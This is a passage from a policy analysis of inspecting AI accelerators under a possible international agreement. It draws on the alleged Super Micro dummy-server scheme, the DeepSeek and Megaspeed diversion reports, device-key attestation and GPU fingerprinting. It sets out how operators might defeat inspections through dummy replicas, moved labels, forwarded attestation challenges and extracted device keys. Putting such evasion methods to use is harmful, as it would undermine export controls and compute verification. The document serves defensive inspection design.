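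Logging off the computers is more complicated when inspectors have come to examine the computers themselves. The operator would need permission to move a customer's job to another server before anyone touched the chip. Moving the job should not destroy the evidence if, as Shavit proposes, the log is in memory that only the chip's firmware can write to. The inspectors would then read a list of hashes from an idle chip without seeing any of the customer's data.

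### Would AI companies and governments accept such rules?

Baker's study concludes that, with the right preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of inspecting AI chips would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. One preparation is to develop a secure way of checking chips without exposing the work on them. The other is to start early with a limited system, since every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers, for instance, accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Rough calculations put the direct cost of chip inspections at or below what countries already accept for nuclear material, if the rules apply only to large-scale AI development in data centres.

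That is a persuasive answer to the objection that no government would ever let inspectors in, but it is less reassuring about evasion. Missiles are huge, and Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. Frontier AI chips are small, not radioactive, and number more than 20 million. In a later paper, Baker, Kulp and other colleagues are accordingly cautious about how soon chip-based checks could withstand a determined state.

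There may also be more sites than Baker's cost estimate assumes. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over distant data centres, and they think inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Seals and mailboxes would still be fairly practical, because their cost rises roughly in line with the number of chips or sites, but simultaneous inspections would be much harder. If an operator split its 100,000 chips among 20 such sites, 20 teams would have to arrive together, and the operator could temporarily move chips from any site they left out to the others.

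## The Super Micro indictment: dummy servers under real serial numbers

American prosecutors allege that in 2025 a company in Southeast Asia filled rented warehouses with fake AI servers to hide from inspectors that it had sent the real ones to China. The inspectors, who were checking compliance with US export controls, only had to establish that the servers were still there, yet the replicas apparently passed at least one audit.

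The allegations come from an indictment that a federal court in Manhattan unsealed on 19 March 2026. One of the three defendants has since pleaded guilty, but no jury has heard the evidence.

### The buyer and the route to China

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the charges. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the server maker Super Micro, sat on its board and was senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

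The indictment calls the buyer only "Company-1". Liaw and Chang allegedly told its executives to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The servers held Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment. Exporting them to China required a licence, which neither Super Micro nor the defendants had.

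Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, which The Wire China estimates was about 5% of Super Micro's revenue. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. New US export restrictions were due to start on 13 May. Months earlier, according to the indictment, Liaw had texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*).

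Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious, and as the orders grew it put shipments on hold and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang helped produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

### Three inspections, from late 2024 to December 2025

The compliance team's first audit began in late 2024. According to the indictment, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Super Micro employee, to carry it out. Company-1 therefore had little need to deceive the inspector, and its orders continued.

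The team planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. By then the real servers were in China, so Sun and Chang allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with "dummy" servers, which were non-working physical replicas packed in Super Micro's boxes. Sun expected to need about 100 people, plus forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. Gerut writes of hundreds of dummies at this audit, while the Justice Department says the defendants staged thousands. The larger figure fits better with Sun's message to Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

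The replicas probably did not have to fool anyone at close range. At least one auditor was off-site at the time, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. Sun instead sent this auditor photographs and videos of the dummies, according to Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*. Photographs can show that a warehouse is full of correctly labeled boxes, but the inspected party chose what to photograph.

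In December 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent an officer for an export-control check. Before the officer arrived, Sun and another broker unboxed some of the dummies from August. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the boxes and the dummies, then repacked everything. Surveillance cameras recorded this. During the visit, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

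Some press reports get the order of events wrong. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, places the use of the hair dryer before the company's own audit, but the Justice Department places it before the Commerce Department's visit. The Justice Department says only that the men staged the dummies "in an attempt to pass" that inspection, so the officer may have recognized them as fakes. The grand jury's indictment followed three months later. In its statement, the Justice Department does not explain what prompted the investigation, who owned the cameras or when investigators obtained the footage.

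The statement also doesn't give the notice period for any of the visits, but the preparations suggest that Company-1 had at least a day or two. If each dummy took one person an hour to unpack, label and repack, 100 people would have needed 21 hours for 2,107 dummies, plus the time to make them and hire the crew. Inspectors who arrived unannounced in the summer might therefore have found empty floors or unlabelled dummies.

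By December, shorter notice would have helped less because the replicas already existed. The relabelling suggests they still had the wrong serial numbers, perhaps because the officer wanted to see particular shipments. If so, naming the shipments only on arrival would have made the deception harder. But a company that keeps a correctly labelled dummy for every missing server doesn't need advance notice.

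### The company's response and the state of the prosecution

Super Micro is not a defendant. On the day of the arrests, it put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Liaw resigned from the board the next day. The chief executive, Charles Liang, says the company was a victim. *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* (Gerut, 2026) reports that two independent directors opened an investigation in April with help from outside lawyers and forensic accountants. The company also began reviewing its export compliance. In August, it said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

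The board had investigated before, in 2024, the year prosecutors say the scheme began. After Ernst & Young resigned as the company's auditor, a one-member committee reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade export controls.

*Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) cites David Rybicki, a defence lawyer with no stated role in the case, who said the compliance staff had apparently failed to detect a "Potemkin warehouse". That seems slightly unfair to staff who had held up the shipments. Lack of authority may have been a bigger problem than lack of suspicion, since one of the people pressing them to release the servers sat on the board. An inspector under an AI agreement would need to be independent of the operator's sales staff, and an accredited auditor paid by the operator might not be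 independent enough.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The court first set the trial for 2 November (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*). It moved the date to March 2027 after Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena that could produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026).

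Sun also pleaded not guilty at first, but pleaded guilty on 8 October under a deal with prosecutors. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027 and that Chang has yet to appear in court. Sun admitted four counts, including conspiracy to defraud the United States and obstruction of justice, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026). The plea makes the broad outline of the scheme much more credible, but it does not establish what Liaw knew.

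### Why counting more boxes would not have helped

This was substitution on a much larger scale than in the worked example above, where the operator knew which 60 chips the inspector had selected and needed about three fakes. Company-1 had allegedly sent away so much of its stock that it had to fill whole warehouses with dummy servers.

A fraud of that size should be very easy to catch if the examination can tell a dummy from a server, because when every box holds a dummy, the inspector needs to open only one. In the substitution formula, f is then 1, so the chance of detection depends almost entirely on the catch rate, q. An inspector who only reads labels has a catch rate of zero against flawless copies, and would find nothing even after checking 2,107 boxes.

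The labels failed because they could be stuck on any server, and nothing tied their serial numbers to the chips or showed that a server contained any. Prosecutors do not say where each sticker came from, but the stickers were useful only if their numbers matched servers that Company-1 had bought. An inspector comparing them with the sales records would have found that every number matched.

Smugglers can also disguise real chips with false labels. In a separate case, prosecutors say workers in warehouses around New York and New Jersey replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with labels for "SANDKYAN", a nonexistent brand, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). Another defendant in that case allegedly agreed to tell the people inspecting the relabelled chips not to say the chips were bound for China, according to the U.S. Department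 of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. An operator could combine the two methods by giving a real chip an invented identity and leaving a dummy to match its registry entry. Inspectors would then have to look for disguised chips as well as dummies.

The case also shows that making thousands of fakes is affordable for a company like Company-1, which made $2.5 billion in purchases. In the worked example, inspectors draw serial numbers on arrival, so the operator must prepare a substitute for every implicated chip. That is expensive if each substitute has to work, but much less so if an empty metal casing will do. Better examinations would therefore make cheating more expensive as well as easier to catch.

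### Checks that could have exposed the dummies

An auditor could have started by comparing the server count with Company-1's accounts. If an eight-chip server cost $400,000, the 2,107 units in the August audit would have been worth about $840 million, a third of what Company-1 bought over the two years. Some of those purchases came after August, but the auditor could have asked where the other servers were running and visited the data centres named in the false leases. Buying such expensive machines in a hurry and leaving them in boxes is also odd enough to justify examining the boxes properly, though it proves little, because a buyer may be waiting for a building or a power connection.

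One lesson Avellar and Grunewald draw from the case is that the company should send its representatives' names and credentials before a visit, so that inspectors can check them on arrival. This requires notice, which helps an operator prepare. On a surprise visit, the officer could instead have phoned the law firm and asked for Michael.

A tamper-evident label, which tears or changes colour when peeled or heated, would have made the hair dryer much less useful. It would not stop someone from printing a new label with the same number, and insiders at the manufacturer may have access to genuine blank labels. The men in this case allegedly had the manufacturer's own boxes.

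Seals would work as well on boxed servers as on spares. An independent inspector at the factory would have to check each box's contents, apply a numbered seal and record the number. Company-1 could still say it had opened some boxes to test the servers, so inspectors would need to look inside any box with a broken seal.

Inspectors could expose a hollow replica of a 130-kilogram server in a couple of minutes by weighing the box unopened. This check takes the least effort, and in August they could have used it on a large sample in each warehouse. But weighing can't distinguish a server from a replica of the same weight, so inspectors would still need to open a few of the boxes that passed.

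An inspector who opens a server's case can look for the accelerators and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's record of which chips went into which server. The chips sit under large heatsinks, so a quick look under the lid may not be enough. Removing a heatsink takes a trained technician and can damage the server. An owner could reasonably refuse to have this done to every machine, but not to two or three that the inspector picks at random.

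An inspector can detect non-working replicas by powering on a few servers chosen at random. Suppose Company-1 had kept one real server for every nine dummies. If the inspector chose three at random, the chance that all three were real would be only about one in 1,000. The inspector has to choose the servers, because Sun could have steered them towards the working ones.

A smaller diversion would take longer to find. If only one box in 20 held a dummy, the same share as in the worked example, the inspector would again need to sample about 60 servers. Starting them, at half an hour each, would take one team about 30 hours.

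Testing servers in the warehouse also poses practical problems. Based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for data centres, an eight-chip H100 server needs about 8 kilowatts at full load, including cooling. A building that charges electric forklifts could probably run one server at a time, but some server models also need liquid coolant. Inspectors could bring a portable test rig, or escort the selected servers to a data centre and keep them in sight on the way.

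Once a server is running, the inspector should also time it on a short computing task. Otherwise an old server with a new label might pass just by switching on. A machine that matches the speed of eight H100s almost certainly contains comparable hardware, and a smuggler would gain little by leaving something that valuable behind.

This test is much weaker for inspections of training runs, however. The operator in the worked example has 95,000 innocent, working chips, and any of them would pass under a copied serial number. The test would prove that the inspected chip is a working H100, but not that it is the one the inspector selected.

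Avellar and Grunewald suggest attestation, a cryptographic check of a chip's identity. A hair dryer cannot move a chip's secret key to another chip the way it can move a serial number label. The inspector would need a trustworthy record of which keys belong to which serial numbers. A boxed server has no power and cannot sign anything, so inspectors would have to select stored servers at random and power them temporarily, as they would to test whether the servers work.

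## Accelerators said to have moved after inspection: the DeepSeek and Megaspeed reports

A working server would pass every test that could have exposed Company-1's dummies, but its owner could still ship it to China a week later. Press reports describe smugglers supplying the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek in this way. US officials have also been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, diverted some of it to China. No court has tested either account.

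### The "phantom data centres" in the DeepSeek report

The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. Its sources, six unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, said smugglers sent the chips to data centres in countries allowed to buy them, then dismantled the servers and brought the equipment into China in pieces. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) says the chips left the data centres only after clearing an inspection by server makers. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* places the data centres in Southeast Asia and says Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the chips there before dealers took the hardware through customs under false pretences.

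The smugglers reportedly relied on eight-chip servers, which are easier to transport and maintain than larger systems. If "several thousand" means 4,000, the chips would have filled 500 of these servers. At the worked example's assumed rate of 40 servers an hour, staff could have emptied the building in twelve and a half hours. Nvidia's larger systems link 72 chips in one liquid-cooled rack weighing well over a tonne, which makes them harder to smuggle, though one has since turned up in Shanghai.

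Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had no evidence of phantom data centres, though it follows up any report of smuggling. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had already asked Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. How much the lack of evidence means depends on how many sites anyone revisited, because a check made only at installation can't detect a later removal.

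Six sources are a lot for a story of this kind, but readers can't tell how many saw the servers and how many only heard about them. Nvidia's general position has since changed. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He was not confirming the DeepSeek story in particular.

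### What Megaspeed bought and what inspectors saw

Megaspeed, which split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to customers including the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Nvidia says US rules permitted these rentals, so Megaspeed's Chinese customers are not evidence that any chips moved.

Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). The hardware contained 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, just ahead of a US permit system for the region that President Trump later scrapped.

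The inspections are much less well documented. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) says that investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, Bureau of Industry and Security agents and Singaporean law-enforcement officials carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The statement doesn't give a count of chips, say which sites the agents saw or how much notice the company had, or mention a return visit.

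Huang testified that some of Megaspeed's equipment was still in boxes and that Nvidia met resistance when it tried to examine certain units, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-ship list in June 2025. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office also describes officials finding export-controlled chips in boxes.

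By then Nvidia was vouching for Megaspeed. It told CNBC, in a statement that CryptoRank reproduces, that it had visited several of the company's sites "yet again" that week and found a small commercial cloud. In mid-November Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said only that it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again.

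The published numbers do not support that confidence. Inventory details shared with US officials show that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres, but Megaspeed had imported at least 68,000. Nvidia said it had also inspected separate warehouses, but declined to say whether they held the rest. If the data centres held 5,000 Blackwells, the warehouses would have had to hold about 63,000, worth some $2 billion at Megaspeed's average import price.

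The explanation could be innocent, since a company that rushed to buy before a new rule took effect could easily have ended up with more servers than places to run them. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about a kilowatt per H100, 136,000 chips would need at least 136 megawatts, and a site that size takes time to build. Malaysia's trade ministry said in December 2025 that it had no clear evidence of violations. But by then most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months, a long time to leave $2 billion of hardware idle.

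### The evidence of late 2026

On 29 October 2026, Huang said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal*, 2026). Twelve days later, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Bloomberg's finding that the company kept importing after Nvidia cut it off. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, $787 million would buy about 23,000 chips, or fewer if they were newer, more expensive models. If the chips arrived after the cut-off, none of them could have been there for the government's check in June 2025.

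Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers, which makes a block by Nvidia easier to get round. Huang told senators that Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed's affiliates, including some it had learned about from recent reporting.

Later in November, Bloomberg traced a 72-chip rack in China to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to Bonifacic's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (2026). Gigabyte said it had shipped the server to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Bloomberg has linked the Shanghai data centre to Megaspeed, which the United States blacklisted that month, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia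 comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026).

The rack is the most concrete evidence of diversion so far, because it is a specific machine that its maker says went somewhere else. This evidence does not show who moved the rack or whether Megaspeed ever had it. The rack also holds only 72 chips, while the gap in Megaspeed's inventory may be tens of thousands. Other documented diversions through the region are also small. The research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, or 0.3 per cent of the value of Megaspeed's imports.

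Congress learned little about the counts. In a closed interview with House members on 1 December, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, said Huang now accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, as Gioino (2026) reports in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*. In written testimony to the Senate two days after the interview, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips. A chief executive need not know such figures from memory, but if Nvidia did count every chip, it could settle much of the argument by publishing the total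 beside its partners' sales.

Megaspeed denies breaking the rules. It says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, but no charges were public as of 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). A department official told Newsweek that it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The claim that the Commerce Department paused its own inquiry in 2025 rests on unnamed sources.

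### What a second, unannounced visit would add

An export-control check shows where a chip was on one day. An inspector under an AI agreement would also learn about the period before the visit from the chip's log, but not about what happens afterward. If inspectors rarely return, the safest time to move chips is just after they pass an inspection.

Suppose an operator's site with 10,000 chips passes an inspection, and the operator then sends 5,000 of them to a secret site for the prohibited run in the worked example, which takes 294 days. If inspectors come once a year on a fixed date and check only that the chips are there, the operator has 71 days to move them out and back, so it can have all 10,000 in place for both visits.

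If inspectors came unannounced, with a one in six chance of a visit each month (two visits a year on average), the chance of at least one visit during the ten-month run would be 84 per cent. An operator hiding the gap would have to keep it filled the whole time, instead of hiring a crew for one audit as Company-1 allegedly did.

Surprise visits at this rate are too slow to stop smuggling. The average wait is six months, and by then smuggled chips are in another country, where the inspectors may have no right of entry. In the six weeks when Megaspeed did most of its buying, the chance of a visit would have been 24 per cent. Tying visits to deliveries would work better for exports. The seller could hold back each large shipment until inspectors had made a surprise visit to see the previous one. This would cause an honest buyer little trouble as long as the inspectors came promptly.

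The visits also have to cover every place where chips might be. Nvidia went back to Megaspeed's sites several times, but if most of the Blackwells were supposed to be in warehouses, another tour of the data centres would have found the same few thousand.

### Why the return visit should check serial numbers

A recount can miss a diversion if the operator has bought more chips in the meantime. In the example above, the operator could leave the 5,000 chips abroad and buy 5,000 new ones. Under an AI agreement, it would have good reason to do so, because returning the old chips would also bring back logs of the prohibited run. The inspector would count 10,000 chips on both visits. Megaspeed's later imports could have hidden a loss in the same way, even if nobody bought them for that purpose.

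An inspector with a list of the serial numbers present on the first visit would discover the missing chips almost at once. Half the chips on the list are gone, so a random request for five has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one for which the operator could offer only a substitute.

The list must cover all 10,000 chips at the site. If the inspector recorded only the 60 chips examined on the first visit and asked for the same 60 again, the operator could keep those and send away the other 9,940. The second sample must therefore be drawn afresh from all 10,000. The list must also record which chips are in which server because, as Tom's Hardware points out, single accelerators are much harder to trace once they are inside complete systems.

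A random sample would be a quick way to test the claims about Megaspeed. Investigators could take the serial numbers of all 136,000 chips from the sellers' records, draw 60 at random and ask to see those chips the same day. If 30,000 chips were missing, the sample would include about 13 of them on average, and the chance of finding all 60 chips would be less than one in a million. Megaspeed might have sold some chips legally, but it should have papers for those. A full census, led by a law firm that Megaspeed chose, will take far longer, and without a movement freeze the company could shift chips between warehouses during the count.

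The main obstacle to such a test is that the records and the chips are in different countries. American and Taiwanese companies hold many of the sales records, the buyer is in Singapore, and the chips are supposed to be in Malaysia and Indonesia. In September 2025, Singapore asked the United States for help, and it says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker.

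A full list from the first visit would also be useful if a chip later turned up somewhere else. If the agents who went to Megaspeed in June 2025 had recorded every serial number at the sites they saw, investigators could now check whether the Shanghai rack's were among them. A match would prove that the rack left after the inspection. Without a match, investigators would need to find out whether the rack reached Malaysia later or was at a site the agents never saw.

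## Identifying an individual chip: serial numbers, device keys and hardware fingerprints

Comparing serial numbers can expose a missing chip only if each number belongs to the chip it is attached to. Four things can tie a chip to its registry entry: a printed label, a serial number stored in the electronics, a device key (a secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer builds into the chip) and a hardware fingerprint, which reflects small manufacturing differences between chips.

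| Identifier | What a match shows | What copying it takes | Does the chip need power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Somebody attached this number to the object | A printer, or the original label | No |
| Stored serial number | The server reports this number for the chip | Control over what the server reports | Yes |
| Device key | Something holding the registered chip's key answered the inspector | Extracting the key from the original chip | Yes |
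| Hardware fingerprint | The chip behaves like the registered one | A very similar chip, or a fast and accurate simulation | Yes |

The table lists identifiers from easiest to hardest to copy, but the order of the last two, device keys and fingerprints, is provisional. Fingerprints come last because they involve no stored secret that somebody could steal. However, device keys are already in commercial use, and the most relevant fingerprinting experiment so far covered 24 chips.

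### Labels and stored serial numbers

Every Nvidia GPU has a visible sticker with its serial number and a bar code, according to a guide by Nvidia (2023). Inspectors can read the sticker in seconds without powering on the GPU, which helps when they have thousands to count. But someone can print a copy of the sticker or move the original, as in the Super Micro case.

The guide also describes reading the number electronically, either through software running on the server or through the server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to maintain the machine remotely. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn the number into the chip itself. An electronic reading is better evidence than a label because a hollow replica can't produce one. A real chip with a new sticker also fails the check unless someone has changed the stored number to match.

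Both readings pass through equipment the operator controls, so the operator could make the server report a different number. Inspectors can make this harder by moving the chip to their own test server. An easier check is to compare the label, the software reading and the controller's reading, since a forger would have to falsify all three. This check isn't always possible, because some servers have no management controller and some controllers can't list GPU serial numbers.

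### Chip, board and server

A serial number may belong to a chip, to the board it sits on or to the whole server. Nvidia's guide shows separate electronic records for a server's baseboard, for each GPU and for each GPU's own board. The manual for Nvidia's management software says that several GPUs on one board may share a board serial number, and recommends identifying a GPU by its UUID, a separate identifier, or by its slot. A registry can't use the slot to identify a chip, because any chip could be in it.

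These differences matter during repairs, because a technician may replace a faulty baseboard and keep its eight chips, or replace one chip and keep everything else. If the registry listed only servers, the operator in the worked example could replace 5,000 implicated chips in 625 servers with uninvolved ones and still show inspectors 12,500 servers with the right serial numbers. The registry therefore needs an entry for every chip that records its board and server. The operator should report any change to these details as part of the repair.

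### How a chip proves its identity with a device key

A device key is part of the silicon, so it stays with the chip through every repair. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, experimented on H100s to work out much of how Nvidia's system operates. Nvidia burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture, and only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. Nvidia also signs a certificate for the key, so an outsider can confirm that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.

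The chip uses the key for attestation, which *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. Cloud customers rely on it to check a rented machine before trusting it with their data. An inspector could adapt the procedure as follows:

1. Read the chip's certificates and check that they form an unbroken chain of signatures up to Nvidia's root certificate. The inspector uses a separate copy of the root certificate, because the operator's software could supply a false one. An online Nvidia service shows whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain.
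2. Compare the chip's own certificate with the one in the registry for the serial number selected.
3. Send the chip a nonce, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip puts the nonce into a report with 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. It signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives from its built-in secret and the firmware it is running.
5. Check the signature, and check that the nonce is the one sent.
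6. Compare the measurements with the reference values that Nvidia publishes.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the contents of an attestation result, including an overall pass or fail and a separate identifier for the individual GPU. A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware replied. A cloud customer can skip the second step, but the inspector has to check which chip replied, because all 95,000 innocent chips in the worked example would pass.

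The nonce prevents replay, in which somebody records a valid reply and sends it again later. Suppose an operator records a report from an implicated chip in May and ships the chip abroad in June. When an inspector sends a new nonce in July, the May report contains the wrong number, and the operator cannot sign a corrected report without the chip's key. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, a 2026 design for renting computers from strangers, has its validators send a new nonce in every round and reject any reply that doesn't contain it.

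Even with a new nonce, the operator's server could forward the challenge to the implicated chip running in another building and return a correctly signed reply. Inspectors on site can prevent this by first disconnecting the server from every network, or by using their own test server. For remote checks, they would need to measure how long the reply takes.

Inspectors could also ask for the chip's log in the same signed reply. Shavit suggests having the chip sign the hashes in its log with its private key. An operator that forwarded the challenge to a chip with an incriminating log would then get that log back along with the proof of identity. Nvidia's current reports cover firmware and settings but not this log, so this would require new firmware.

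Attestation would also interrupt some work. Nvidia says it is typically a one-time event at startup, so an inspector would have to request a new report instead of accepting the one from the last startup. Nvidia designed the feature for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the owner of the machine. This mode needs particular Intel or AMD processors in the server, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). An operator with other processors would have to move the selected chips to a suitable machine.

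Genuine chips sometimes fail attestation. Nvidia can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel on certain GPUs of the H100's generation so that the owner doesn't have to return the chip. According to an Nvidia advisory, this changes the chip's measurements and can make attestation fail with some driver versions. The inspector should therefore look at which check failed, because a repair may explain a mismatch in the measurements but not a certificate that belongs to a different chip.

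### If somebody copies the key

Someone with physical access to a chip and enough resources may be able to extract its device key. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope for Nvidia's system, and Gu and colleagues also exclude them from their analysis. That is reasonable for cloud computing, where the main worry is a dishonest host or another customer. An operator under inspection, however, may have years of unsupervised access to the hardware and the use of a government's laboratories.

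A copied key would be a far more serious problem than a copied label, because the fake would pass the cryptographic test every time. Shavit expects most attacks that copy a key to leave visible damage, but the damage would be on the original chip, which the operator can keep out of sight. To detect the fake, the inspector would have to notice from a physical examination that it was not a normal accelerator, or find the same key in use in two places.

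Copying keys in bulk would be difficult. Gu and colleagues think that sophisticated physical attacks have a high chance of permanently damaging the chip. If the inspector in the worked example draws serial numbers on arrival, the operator has to copy the keys of all 5,000 implicated chips beforehand. Suppose half the attempts destroy the chip before yielding the key. There is then a 78 per cent chance that the 60 chips selected will include at least one of the 2,500 destroyed chips. The operator could say these chips had broken, but 2,500 is more than five years of normal replacements. An operator that receives the list of selected chips a few days ahead needs to copy only about three keys.

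*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that chips used for verification should be tamper-evident, the standard that nuclear inspectors apply, rather than tamper-proof. That seems right for attestation. Inspectors don't need device keys to be impossible to extract, as long as extracting thousands of them would leave thousands of damaged or missing chips.

The supplier is a harder problem. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into chips, and say that insecure chips may need replacing. A manufacturer that creates keys could in principle keep copies or certify keys for chips that do not exist. Much of Nvidia's design is secret, and Gu and colleagues found that a company talk and its patents differ on which processor inside the GPU handles attestation. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to take an American company's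 word. The parties would need to examine the design together, or use a second identifier that does not depend on Nvidia's keys.

### Fingerprinting 24 H200s

Hardware fingerprints might provide that second identifier. *Hardware Fingerprinting Using HTML5* (2015) repeatedly ran graphics tests on nine desktop computers with the same hardware and software, and each computer gave a consistent fingerprint. In a comparison of different computers, the most demanding test yielded 5.14 bits of information, equivalent to about 35 equally common fingerprints. Telling 100,000 chips apart takes at least 16.6 bits. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) distinguished identical devices by differences in speed between the small processing units inside their GPUs.

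Tee and Happel developed a version of hardware fingerprinting for data-centre chips in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), because they were concerned that operators might extract device keys. Their program makes a chip's processing units race each other. In each round, one thread (a single strand of the program) on each unit waits for a set time, then reads a shared counter and adds one to it. The number it reads shows its place in the order of arrival. Small physical differences affect this order, so the results vary from chip to chip. The program repeats the race many times and joins the results into one long fingerprint.

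A number called a seed determines which thread races on each unit and how long it waits. A new seed produces new races and a new fingerprint, so a stored fingerprint from an old seed is useless. The inspector has to record the chip's fingerprint for each seed before the chip is sold, keep the seeds secret and use each one only once.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s from the cloud provider vast.ai. They ran the program 10 times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For every chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and the other two as inspection readings. They matched each reading to the closest record from any of the 24 chips, and repeated this for the different splits of the runs.

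A single reading identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5 per cent). Taking the better match from two readings identified the right chip every time (95 per cent confidence interval 98.5 to 100 per cent). The second reading helped because two runs on the same chip occasionally differed a lot. In a separate test of eight GPUs and 16 seeds, changing the seed clearly changed the fingerprint.

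This is a good result for a method that needs no extra equipment and no change to the chip. However, the confidence intervals seem to be calculated as if each reading were independent, although all the readings came from 24 chips. The intervals do not show how often two chips in a much larger stock would look alike.

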